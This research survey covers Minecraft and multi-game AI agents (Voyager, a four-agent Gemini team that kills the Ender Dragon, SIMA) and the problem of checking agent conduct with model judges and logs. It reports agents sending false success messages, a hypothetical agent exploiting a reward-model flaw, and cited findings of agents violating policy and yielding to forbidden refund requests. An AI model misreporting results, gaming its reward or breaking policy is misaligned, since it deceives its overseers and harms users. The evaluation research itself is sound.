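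In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent without training a model. The agent, also called Voyager, uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. GPT-4 had learned a great deal about Minecraft from text on the internet, so Wang and colleagues had it write JavaScript programs to play the game. The programs use *Mineflayer*, an open-source library that lets them read the state of a Minecraft world and control a player.

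Voyager has no fixed goal beyond "discovering as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 receives a description of the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, along with a list of the tasks that have succeeded or failed so far. It then suggests a new task that isn't too hard. A player in a desert, for example, might do better to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. Wang and colleagues call this way of choosing tasks the *automatic curriculum*.

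GPT-4 next writes a program for the task, and Mineflayer runs it. The results come back as text. In one case, the program reported that it needed two more planks to make sticks. In another, it crashed because GPT-4 had asked for an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. An axe made from acacia wood is just a wooden axe.

A second copy of GPT-4 then checks the player's state against the task to determine whether the program succeeded. If it didn't, the second copy suggests changes and the first rewrites the program. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

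Voyager stores each successful program in a *skill library*, filed under a description of what it does. For every new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can call them from the new program. A longer program can then make a stone shovel with a single line that calls an earlier one.

Wang and colleagues measured progress in *prompting iterations*, or rounds of writing and running a program, and set a limit of 160. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents they tested. They ran each agent three times and also recorded how long it took to reach each level of tools. The best of the other agents was AutoGPT, a general-purpose program that has GPT-4 split a goal into smaller ones.

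| First tool of each kind | Voyager | Voyager without skill library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 iterations | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102, in one run of three | never | never |

Removing or replacing Voyager's parts one at a time showed which ones mattered. With a random choice of tasks instead of the automatic curriculum, Voyager found 93% fewer items because it often attempted tasks without the necessary tools or materials. Without the second copy of GPT-4 to check for success, it found 73% fewer. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many different items as it did with GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5.

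The skill library seems to have helped mainly with speed. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but took longer. With only three attempts per task, a difference of one success means little.

A language model judges whether the agent has succeeded, and it is sometimes wrong. GPT-4 once failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the player had beaten the spider. The curriculum also included mistakes, such as a task that called for a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

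Mineflayer handles much of the gameplay for Voyager. To get one log, VPT has to recognise a tree, walk up to it, aim, and keep the attack key pressed, whereas Voyager's programs contain lines like `mineBlock(bot, "acacia_log", 1)` and the underlying code does the rest. Mineflayer also lists nearby blocks and creatures, so Voyager doesn't need vision. Hafner and colleagues point out that Mineflayer was engineered specifically for Minecraft. Wang and colleagues agree that it would be unfair to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, and they didn't attempt it.

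Voyager used a version of GPT-4 that couldn't process images, so it had trouble with tasks that depend on appearance. It built a house only with help from people, who either criticised the results or broke the job into small steps.

### Four agents and the Ender Dragon

For three years after Voyager, most reported long-range results for language-model agents in Minecraft were about making tools, up to diamond ones. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu at Google DeepMind reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents had completed a much longer task, in which they started with bare hands and killed the Ender Dragon, the closest thing the game has to a final opponent.

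The dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End. To get there, a player first needs good tools and a portal to the Nether, a dimension full of lava. Creatures called blazes and Endermen drop the ingredients for Eyes of Ender. A thrown Eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure with a portal to the End. The player also needs Eyes to open that portal. In the End, ten crystals on tall pillars keep restoring the dragon's health. Faldor and colleagues count 13 steps, each dependent on earlier ones.

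The four players were copies of one general-purpose coding agent, each using the language model Gemini 4 Argon and running on its own cloud machine. The agents received the standard Mineflayer library and its route-finding plug-in, with no added helper functions, curriculum or skill library. They played in a random world on Easy difficulty.

The agents were told that they were a team of four and were given one paragraph of instructions about the game. Their goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon from the world's starting point, and "Any means of meeting it within the rules of survival mode is permitted". They could divide the work as they liked. Their other instructions were the ones this agent gets for any job, such as to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory, and report honestly.

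Like Voyager, the agents wrote short programs and read the text that came back. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, because the agent spent the rest reading, thinking and writing. Minecraft doesn't pause while the agent does this, which may have contributed to the number of deaths.

Ten minutes in, a player called janesick used the game's chat to propose a division of labour. Another, auratian, replied with a different plan, and the players soon settled into roles. gyldenia looked for food and supplies, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal. They lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

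The agents progressed more slowly in the Nether. An Enderman teleports towards any player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall, so three of the agents built shelters two blocks high, where the Endermen came to them but couldn't get in. After five and a half hours, the team had 15 of the pearls it needed. It took over six hours to bring the powder from the blazes back to the ordinary world. On one trip, janesick burned to death carrying 12 portions of the powder.

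To find the stronghold, janesick threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's base and 43 metres from the portal room. On the way there, auratian drowned while carrying all 12 Eyes. Items that a dead player drops disappear after a few minutes, so janesick and auratian sent bulicame the exact position and deadline, and bulicame collected the Eyes with two and a half minutes left. The portal opened after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

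The fight took the rest of the run, nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote themselves rules, such as approaching only when it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped to their deaths in the void so that the empty dimension would unload and the dragon would reset.

About 21 hours into the run, auratian worked out that the crystals were healing the dragon, and that a player could reach them by stacking dirt beside the pillars. Many human players know about the crystals, and the fact probably appeared many times in Gemini 4 Argon's training data, so the delay suggests that the agents didn't always use what the model had learned. The agents destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes. After another 39 minutes, bulicame, down to 2.5 of 20 health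 points, struck the final blow against the dragon.

The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes, from the first program to the dragon's death. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, of which 22% ended in an error, and exchanged 229 chat messages. They died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. The run up to the win would have cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price and twice that at the standard price. Including a fifth agent that monitored the game and another day of activity after the win, the total at the introductory price is about $810.

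Voyager was designed with a skill library. The Argon agents had only a general instruction to make reusable tools, but they built something similar. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in how Mineflayer crafts items. All four agents used a helper function that works around the fault, and it appears in 655 of the programs.

Some of the agents' messages to one another were false. One of auratian's programs announced a success that hadn't happened, and auratian retracted it two minutes later, explaining that the message came from "an unguarded script branch". Janesick reported coming back with 12 portions of blaze powder one second after burning to death, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The server's log records the win independently of the agents' messages.

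### How much the dragon's death proves

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that they describe a single run. It was the first they tried, so they didn't pick it out from among failed runs, but one success is little evidence of reliability. If agents set up this way killed the dragon only one time in ten, a first attempt would still have a 10% chance of succeeding.

The run had 605 deaths even on Easy difficulty, where monsters still attack but do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger can't kill a player. The game server restarted six times, interrupting play for about 20 minutes in all.

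The agents had information that no human player gets. Mineflayer gave them the locations of blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, down to the number of its current phase of behaviour. Faldor and colleagues consider playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard much harder. They note that the fastest people finish a random world in under seven minutes, while players report a median of 45 hours for the main story. The agents' 27 hours aren't comparable with these times, because there were four players, the game was on an easy setting and they didn't need to look at a screen.

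Gemini 4 Argon had also learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. Faldor and colleagues present the run as a test of whether an agent can turn such knowledge into working programs for more than a day, not of whether it can master an unfamiliar game. XLand's designers wanted to know how an agent copes with games it has never encountered, and a win in one of the world's best-documented games can't show that.

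Nor was this the first time that software had killed the dragon. Faldor and colleagues mention two earlier community projects:

- A developer using the name AI Bengineering reported a win on 15 September 2026 by a single agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5. It played on Normal difficulty, which is harder than Easy, but it had 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft.
- A project by a developer named Malde paired one model that planned with another that chose actions. It used a fixed world known from speedruns, in which players race to finish the game, and the Peaceful setting, which removes most hostile monsters.

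Google DeepMind's claim to be first therefore depends on the agents playing in a random world with no game-specific tools beyond the standard Mineflayer library. But these conditions do make the result better evidence of what the agents can do themselves, because people had done less of the work for them.

### From a Minecraft player to a general agent

Taken in order, these agents reached steadily harder goals, but they weren't playing the same game in any practical sense.

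| Agent | What it receives | What it does | Where its skill comes from | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Screen images | Keys and mouse | Videos of people, then practice in the game | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | Screen images, inventory, health | Menu of game commands | Practice in the game and in a world model | Every trained agent found a diamond |
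| Dreamer 4 | Screen images | Keys and mouse | Recordings of people, then practice in a world model | Diamond in 0.7% of one-hour games |
| Voyager | Text about the game's state | Programs | A language model's general training | Diamond tool in one run of three |
| Argon team | Text about the game's state | Programs | A language model's general training | Ender Dragon, in one run |

VPT's training, from the videos to the reward for planks, covers only Minecraft, and the finished network can do nothing else. The Argon agent is a general coding agent that Google DeepMind placed in the game, with the same tools and nearly the same instructions as when it works on software.

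When VPT does something unexpected, the behavior probably comes from its Minecraft videos or its rewards, and the finding applies to other agents only by analogy. If the Argon agent misreports a result in the game, the cause may be a habit that it also has when it writes software for a company. Researchers then have a more direct reason to care about the finding, but the habit is harder to trace because a general model's training is so large.

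The newer agents also give researchers more to read. VPT leaves a stream of key presses, 20 times a second, with no explanation of them. The Argon agents left commented programs, chat messages and shared notes. But each Argon agent could also act outside the game, using a command line, a file editor and web search on its cloud machine. The Minecraft server keeps no record of what an agent does with those tools.

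## How does SIMA follow instructions across many games?

VPT learned to play only Minecraft, and Voyager depends on a code library that works only in that game. With SIMA, Google DeepMind is trying to train one agent that follows a person's instructions in many games, including some it has never played. Because the agent plays by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, researchers don't have to build new controls for each game.

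Success is harder to define for SIMA than in XLand, where a program generated and scored every goal. SIMA's users give instructions in plain language. One might ask it to "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", and no commercial game records whether that has been done.

### SIMA 1: instructions that take ten seconds

In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained the first version of SIMA on research environments and commercial games, such as the Viking survival game Valheim, the space game No Man's Sky, and Goat Simulator 3. Some of the people who supplied the training data played in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Others played freely and described their actions afterwards. Like VPT, the agent learned by behavioural cloning. Most of its instructions, such as "collect carbon" or "go to your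 ship", take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

An agent that imitates people can succeed without using the instruction at all. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, cutting the carrot is a good guess whatever the user typed. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore ran the policy twice at each step, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerated the difference:

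π_CFG = π(image, instruction) + λ [π(image, instruction) − π(image, no instruction)]

Here π stands for the raw scores the network gives each action before turning them into probabilities, and λ controls how much to amplify the instruction's effect on those scores. Suppose the jump key scores 3 when the instruction is "jump" and 1 when there is no instruction. With λ = 1, its new score is 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. An action that scores the same with or without the instruction keeps its score. This technique, *classifier-free guidance*, made the agent noticeably better at following instructions in the research environments.

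The main result is that SIMA 1, which trained on many worlds, did 67% better on average across seven environments than specialist agents that each trained on only one. The gain is relative, so it would raise a specialist's success rate of 30% to about 50%. SIMA 1 also had more training data than any specialist. The comparison therefore shows that skills learned in one game help in another, but it doesn't show that variety is better than an equal amount of extra practice in a single game.

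The team also trained agents on all the environments but one and tested them on the one left out. According to Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), these agents scored about 90% as well as the specialists. They were good at things that work similarly in every environment, such as walking down a hill, and worse at anything specific to the new game. In some cases, the parts of the network that process images had already been trained on pictures from the new game. They had not been trained on pictures from Goat Simulator 3, and the agent still did about as well there as the specialist.

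On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA 1 succeeded 34% of the time, while experienced players succeeded 60% of the time. The judges were strict and failed players who did something irrelevant first, such as opening the starship's menu before recharging a mining beam. An agent that had never received any instructions, in training or in the test, succeeded 11% of the time. An agent can evidently complete some tasks out of habit, so its success rate overstates how often it acts because a person asked it to.

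### SIMA 2: a language model with a keyboard

SIMA 1 could follow only instructions worded like those in its training data, and it couldn't reply. Its successor, SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model from Google's Gemini family (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025).

The model receives an instruction, a stream of 720p screen images and the conversation so far, including its own previous reasoning and replies. It gets no information about the game's internal state. At each step, it writes text in a fixed format and chooses whether to include any of three things: reasoning that the user doesn't normally see, speech addressed to the user, and actions. A simple program converts the actions into mouse clicks, small mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keyboard keys.

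The agent can do new kinds of task because it produces all three in one output. In No Man's Sky, a user asked it to look at some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. The agent walked over, read the text on the screen, and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. When another user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and went there. It can also follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although all the gameplay in its training data came with English text.

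Training began with fine-tuning on recordings of people playing, mixed with data from Gemini's pretraining so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities. The recordings show what people did but not what they were thinking, so Bolton and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to go with a relatively small number of good recordings. They call the result *bridge data*. It includes moments when the agent does nothing, to teach it to stop when it has finished.

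The way bridge data was made is a reason to be careful with SIMA 2's explanations. Gemini Pro had no access to the players' real reasons, so it wrote reasons that fitted the pictures and key presses. SIMA 2 learned from these written reasons to produce plausible reasoning alongside its actions. That reasoning may well guide the actions, as it appears to in the red house example, but before using it as evidence of the agent's aims, researchers should test whether changing the reasoning changes the actions.

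The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task had a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a rule for recognising success. To create the tasks, the team put people at random points in the games, asked them to suggest things to do nearby, and discarded any task that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed. The agent earned a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the scene, and some tasks had extra rewards for staying controllable.

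### How well SIMA 2 plays

SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games and research environments it trained on, and Bolton and colleagues report that it nearly closes the gap with human players. The gain was similar whether people judged the attempts from video or programs scored them, mostly from on-screen text. SIMA 1's success rate is low partly because the new tests are harder. In some, an agent fails if it keeps pressing keys after completing the task.

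The small gap between SIMA 2 and people partly reflects the time limits on some tasks. The human players knew the games well, but some limits were as short as three seconds, and people lost time to network delays or to not being ready. They did better when Bolton and colleagues removed the limits. SIMA 2 comes close to people at short tasks done in a hurry, especially handling objects or using machines. It is much weaker at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for instance, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then give chase if the deer runs.

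The main test of whether these skills carry over to unfamiliar worlds used ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft. SIMA 2 had trained on neither game, and it beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 different starting worlds. SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task there, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds, though this count doesn't measure how reliably it did so.

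For comparison, Bolton and colleagues recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts at a sample of the tasks, these players succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team had to use first attempts because people learned the basics of a new game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2's weights and memory don't let it improve nearly that fast, so the comparison leaves out one of the main advantages people have. Bolton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed mostly by searching badly.

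ASKA is a better test than Minecraft. Gemini's pretraining data contains a great deal about Minecraft, so SIMA 2 had probably been trained on many descriptions of creepers and crafting tables before it first played the game. The team chose ASKA partly because it came out only in June 2024.

The team also tested the agent on The Gunk, a dark, story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. With instructions from a person, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. It worked out how to use the device from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen.

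### What the game training added and what it cost

Ordinary Gemini models play these games badly. When Bolton and colleagues gave them the same controls as SIMA 2, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2's skill at using the controls therefore comes mostly from its training on games.

The four agents that killed the Ender Dragon had no such training, but they used a newer Gemini model and played through Mineflayer rather than from the screen. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. A general model that seems incapable through one interface can perform very well through another, so a safety test that uses only the harder interface could miss behaviour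 the model can produce.

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. Bolton and colleagues compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on three tests that have nothing to do with games:

| Test | Change after fine-tuning | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
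| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The percentages are relative to the original model's score. Bolton and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which is fair compared with earlier game and robot models that lost the ability to hold a conversation, but losing almost a fifth of a science score is still a real change. None of the three tests measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which would matter more for learning about Gemini's safety from SIMA 2's behaviour.

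### Practising without people

SIMA 2 still fails often in a new game, and paying people to record more play takes time and money. Bolton and colleagues tried having the agent practise by itself, with Gemini models in two other roles:

1. A *task setter* looks at the current scene and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A *reward model* watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent did what it was told and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
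4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the improved agent goes back to the first step.

XLand's training also picked tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, but it used the exact reward to identify them. The task setter here uses the reward model's scores to identify which skills need work. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of paired attempts.

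In the first experiment, SIMA 2 practised a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries and sleeping in a shelter. At first it scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

The same reward model supplied the training signal and scored the final test, which weakens this result. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Hypothetically, if the reward model counted a campfire as out whenever it disappeared from view, the agent could get a high score by turning around. Bolton and colleagues show the agent putting out a campfire, so it did learn at least some of what they wanted. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent completed a task or exploited a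 mistake in the reward model.

Their second experiment is more convincing. This time the task setter chose the tasks, concentrating on the skills a player needs to advance in ASKA. The agent gradually learned to use the game's crafting menu, which had given it trouble. Then a person guided it through a new game, and within an hour it had built a shelter. The original SIMA 2 didn't get nearly that far. A shelter comes after several steps in ASKA's technology tree, so building one shows progress without relying on Gemini's assessment. But this was a demonstration, and Bolton and colleagues don't give a success rate.

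Google DeepMind also says in its *SIMA 2* announcement (2025) that one version's experience can help train the next. People would then contribute less and less to the data that shapes the agent, and a scoring mistake could carry over from version to version.

### Worlds that another model generates

The team also tested SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that turns a description or an image into a scene the user can move around in. The scenes were photorealistic streets and landscapes, unlike anything in SIMA 2's game training. The agent could find its way to particular places and objects in many of them.

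Bolton and colleagues then ran the practice loop in urban scenes and tested the agent in natural ones. It improved on nearly all the urban tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the natural tasks, such as going to a red mushroom, even though it hadn't practised them. This is early evidence that practice in one kind of generated world helps in another, but nearly all the tasks were about reaching a place or object, and Gemini again did the scoring.

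Genie 3 has the same drawback for safety research as Dreamer 4's world model: neither keeps an exact record of what is in the world. If the picture is ambiguous and the reward model misreads it, researchers have no exact record of the mushroom to check the reward against.

Bolton and colleagues hope that agents like SIMA 2 will eventually control robots. Togelius is open to the idea but points out that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

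### Limits and precautions

SIMA 2 has trouble with long, multi-step tasks and with checking whether it has reached its goal. Its memory is short because processing a longer history would make it too slow to play in real time. Precise control and understanding of complicated 3D scenes are also unsolved problems, according to Bolton and colleagues.

Gemini Pro directs SIMA 2 and partly makes up for its short memory. It periodically reviews recent video, writes a summary for its own later use, and sends SIMA 2 its next instruction. In one demonstration, a user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The agent then went left when told to go right, and opened the inventory when told to close it. A log that left out the first instruction would make the agent look persistently disobedient, so anyone checking its conduct needs the whole conversation as well as the record of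 its actions.

The precautions for SIMA 1 were mostly about the choice of games. Abi Raad and colleagues worried that an agent could learn violent behaviour or stereotypes from games, so they excluded several that were scientifically interesting but violent. They kept Teardown, in which players carry out heists, and Goat Simulator 3, in which most quests involve causing havoc. These games are comic and nobody gets hurt, but an agent that learns by imitation learns to cause havoc without necessarily learning that this is acceptable only in a game.

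Bolton and colleagues single out SIMA 2's ability to improve itself as a reason for caution. They worked with Google DeepMind's responsible development team and gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers. They don't specify which tests a self-improved version would have to pass before more people could use it.

### From offline practice to a shared universe

No successor to SIMA 2 had appeared by August 2026, when Moufarek and Bolton set out Google DeepMind's plans for EVE Online with its developer, Fenris Creations. The game has run continuously since 2003. Its players have built their own economy, formed alliances and fought wars, and a decision can have consequences for years.

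The research is meant to help agents learn new skills without forgetting old ones, remember things for far longer than current models can, plan weeks or even years ahead, and deal with many other players. SIMA 2 is weak at two of these, memory and long-term planning.

The work starts in an offline copy of EVE Online. The next step is EVE Frontier, a related game that lets players program some of its structures, so the rules can change. The researchers want to study how people and agents get along in that persistent world. They would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online, or its first-person companion EVE Vanguard, only once the agents' capabilities are "mature".

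An offline copy has no live players for an agent to cheat, bargain with or befriend, so researchers can't learn from the first stage how an agent treats real people. They will start to learn this in EVE Frontier, where the agent's mistakes can already make other players lose ships or time. Moufarek and Bolton also describe the condition for entering the live games in terms of capability, and they name no standard of conduct that the agents would have to meet first.

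## Does checking stay cheap when the tasks are open?

Before agents can join a live game, someone has to decide what conduct to require of them and then check whether they meet that standard. Researchers are partly right to hope that checking will be easy in a game world. The computer already records what agents do, which takes little work however open the task is, but judging what those actions amount to takes more work as goals become looser. Language models can do some of the judging for less money than people, but they make mistakes, which matter most when researchers are looking for something rare.

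### Where exact rules run out

The easiest check is a rule that a program applies to the simulator's state, such as XLand's predicates or a count of the diamonds in a Minecraft inventory. Someone has to write the rule once, but a computer can then apply it to millions of episodes with almost no further effort.

Such rules work for only about half of the tasks in MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark from 2022. It has 1,581 *programmatic* tasks, such as hunting a sheep, for which a program can recognise success from the game's state. The other 1,560 or so are *creative* tasks, which are defined only in words. One of them is to build a life-sized replica of your house. A program can't check the result from the game's state because the simulator records every block of the replica but has no data on the real house to compare it with.

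Zheng and colleagues also object that some of the creative tasks are duplicates and many are too hard even for people. Researchers who need a clear score therefore tend to use the programmatic tasks. The Minecraft test of SIMA 2, for example, took all 50 of its tasks from MineDojo's programmatic set. Evidence then builds up about the goals that are easiest to check, which aren't necessarily the ones that make an open-ended world worth using.

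An exact rule can also be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and a program compares its actions with an answer key. Some answer keys required the agent to break the airline's written policy, and in two tasks a programming error made the check reject correct actions. The paper also measured how often an agent could complete the same task five times out of five. Across 13 models, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were left out.

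### What MCU's 91.5% measures

MCU, Zheng and colleagues' collection of Minecraft tests, replaces most hand-written rules with a model judge. It contains 3,452 *atomic tasks*. Each specifies only a goal, such as mining stone, and leaves the tools, weather and terrain open. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can also process images, writes the game commands that set up a task. The simulator then runs the commands to check that they work.

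GPT-4o also does the judging:

1. It writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity.
2. It receives one frame in every 30 from a video of the attempt. Minecraft runs at 20 frames per second here, so the judge gets one picture for every 1.5 seconds of play.
3. It cites evidence from the pictures and gives each heading one of five scores, from 0 (very poor) to 1 (excellent).

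Zheng and colleagues report that this judge agreed with human ratings 91.5% of the time. For the comparison, 20 experienced players each spent an hour rating videos. In one exercise, a player watched two attempts at the same task and chose one of four answers: the first was better, the second was better, they tied, or both were bad. (Human judges made similar comparisons in BASALT, a Minecraft competition.) The researchers kept only the 236 pairs for which the player had picked a winner, and checked whether the judge's scores favoured the same video.

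The 91.5 is an average of F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision P, the share of the judge's picks that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct picks that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Guessing would score about 50. The average covers all six headings. The score for task progress, the heading closest to success, was 84, but on crafting tasks it was only 62, because success there can depend on small details of the picture.

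So the 91.5% figure describes how well the judge picks the better of two videos when a person has a clear preference, not how often it correctly decides whether an agent succeeded. A judge could be good at this and still be unable to tell whether either of two agents had decorated its cave. Dropping the ties and the pairs in which both attempts were bad also removes many of the hardest cases.

The players also scored 227 single videos. The judge's scores had a correlation with theirs of 0.78 on task progress and 0.63 on creativity, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between two people's scores for the same videos was 0.83 on progress and 0.69 on creativity. The judge's scores therefore match people's nearly as well as people's scores match each other. Because people only partly agree on creativity, even a better judge would have no single agreed score to match.

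Comparing scores is still useful. GROOT, an agent that imitates a sample video, scored 0.85 for progress at sleeping in a bed when the bed stood in front of it in an open field. When the bed was in a house, its score fell to 0.50, and in the videos it sometimes opens a chest or walks out instead. A drop that large is unlikely to come from the judge's errors alone, although each score is an average of only ten attempts.

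On a sample of 30 videos, MCU's judge was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human raters. A rule that reads the inventory would save much more. The judge also scores tasks such as mining dirt, which such a rule could check. The simulator gives evaluators access to the inventory, so they could use exact rules for these tasks and the judge for the rest.

None of the six headings covers harm, so an agent that decorated its cave with flower pots taken from a neighbour's house could still get full marks.

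### How SIMA is scored

SIMA's developers use nearly every kind of check, depending on what each world lets them read. For SIMA 2, the methods were as follows:

| What decides success | Where | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's state | Three research environments (Construction Lab, Playhouse, WorldLab) and MineDojo | A rule for each task |
| On-screen text, pixel colours and the agent's key presses | ASKA, Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Space Engineers, Valheim, Wobbly Life | A rule for each task, written by hand |
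| Human raters | The same games except ASKA and Space Engineers | Five ratings for each video |
| A Gemini model that watches the video | Practice in ASKA and in Genie 3's generated worlds | Scoring instructions adjusted to match human preferences |

Checking success against the simulator's state is easy only for researchers who can read that state. They can do so mostly in research environments because, as *SIMA 2* explains, commercial games don't generally give them access. Valheim, for example, has to track how much wood a player is carrying, but the researchers can't read the number directly, so *SIMA 2* uses text recognition to look for a message on the screen.

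Rules based on the screen also need maintenance. In early tests, an agent could pass by making the right text appear for a moment, perhaps by accident. In many tasks, the team now requires the text to stay on the screen for several seconds. Once written, a rule takes little effort to use, so the team has often increased the number of these tests tenfold or more. But the rules work only for tasks that leave a recognisable sign on the screen or in the agent's actions.

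People judge many of the other tasks. Because they don't always agree, the team collects five ratings per video, so a thousand attempts need 5,000 ratings. For SIMA 1, the judges also needed at least 16 hours of experience playing the game.

Genie 3's worlds are the hardest to check. ASKA's software holds the true position of every berry bush, which the developer could in principle share, but Genie 3 has no such record. *SIMA 2* compares the problem of rewarding an agent from video alone with the one that robots face in the physical world. An agent in a generated street can't injure anyone, but finding out what it did there is about as hard as judging a robot from video of a real street.

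### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose researchers want a model judge to look for misconduct instead of success. In an example with invented numbers, an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its episodes, perhaps by tearing down another player's house. The judge is right 90% of the time, both on episodes with a violation and on episodes without one.

In 1,000 episodes, there are 10 violations, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 clean episodes. The share of its flags that are true is

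9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

That works out to 0.9 true flags and 9.9 false ones per hundred episodes. Anyone who counted every flag as a violation would put the agent's misconduct rate at almost 11% instead of 1%.

The judge is still useful as a filter, because people have to review only 108 episodes to find nine of the ten violations. Replacing the human reviewers would require a judge that makes far fewer mistakes on clean episodes. If it were right about 99% of them, it would raise about 10 false flags, and nearly half of its flags would be correct.

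Real judges can be right on far fewer than 90% of clean cases. Kirgis and colleagues had two language models look for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline and compared the results with their own manual check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 9 of the 25 sound ones. GPT-5 found 23 and wrongly flagged 12. About 73% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's flags were correct, but only because half of the tasks were faulty. If only one task in a hundred were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

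This question was hard to judge, and people didn't fully agree about it either. A team at Amazon had also checked the 50 tasks by hand and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41.

For finding rare and serious acts, such as a coding agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search designed to miss as few cases as possible, with people weeding out the false alarms. In a game world, an exact rule can often do the first pass. A program could list every block that an agent broke inside another player's walls, and a person or model could then review only those moments. This works only for kinds of damage that someone anticipated.

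### When success hides bad conduct

Most tests of agents report only whether the agent succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues argue that researchers also need to examine the logs, meaning the instructions an agent received, each action it took, any reasoning it wrote, and how its work was graded. They cite Levy and colleagues (2025), who tested agents that managed code repositories and online shops through a web browser. The agents had a policy document setting out which actions were safe, and they violated it in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

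A test that checked only the results would have counted all of these as successes. Some of the violations may have been minor, since the policy covered matters such as when an agent needed the user's input before proceeding. The figure also does not apply directly to Minecraft, where agents often have no policy to break. But it is strong evidence that a correct outcome proves little about safety, even when the agent has been given the rules.

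Agents with similar success rates can also behave very differently. In 13 of the sound τ-Bench tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent for something the airline's policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the benchmark's usual measure, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, according to a model judge.

A failing score also doesn't show how the agent behaved. A coding agent scores zero whether it makes a small typing error or deletes an entire branch of a project.

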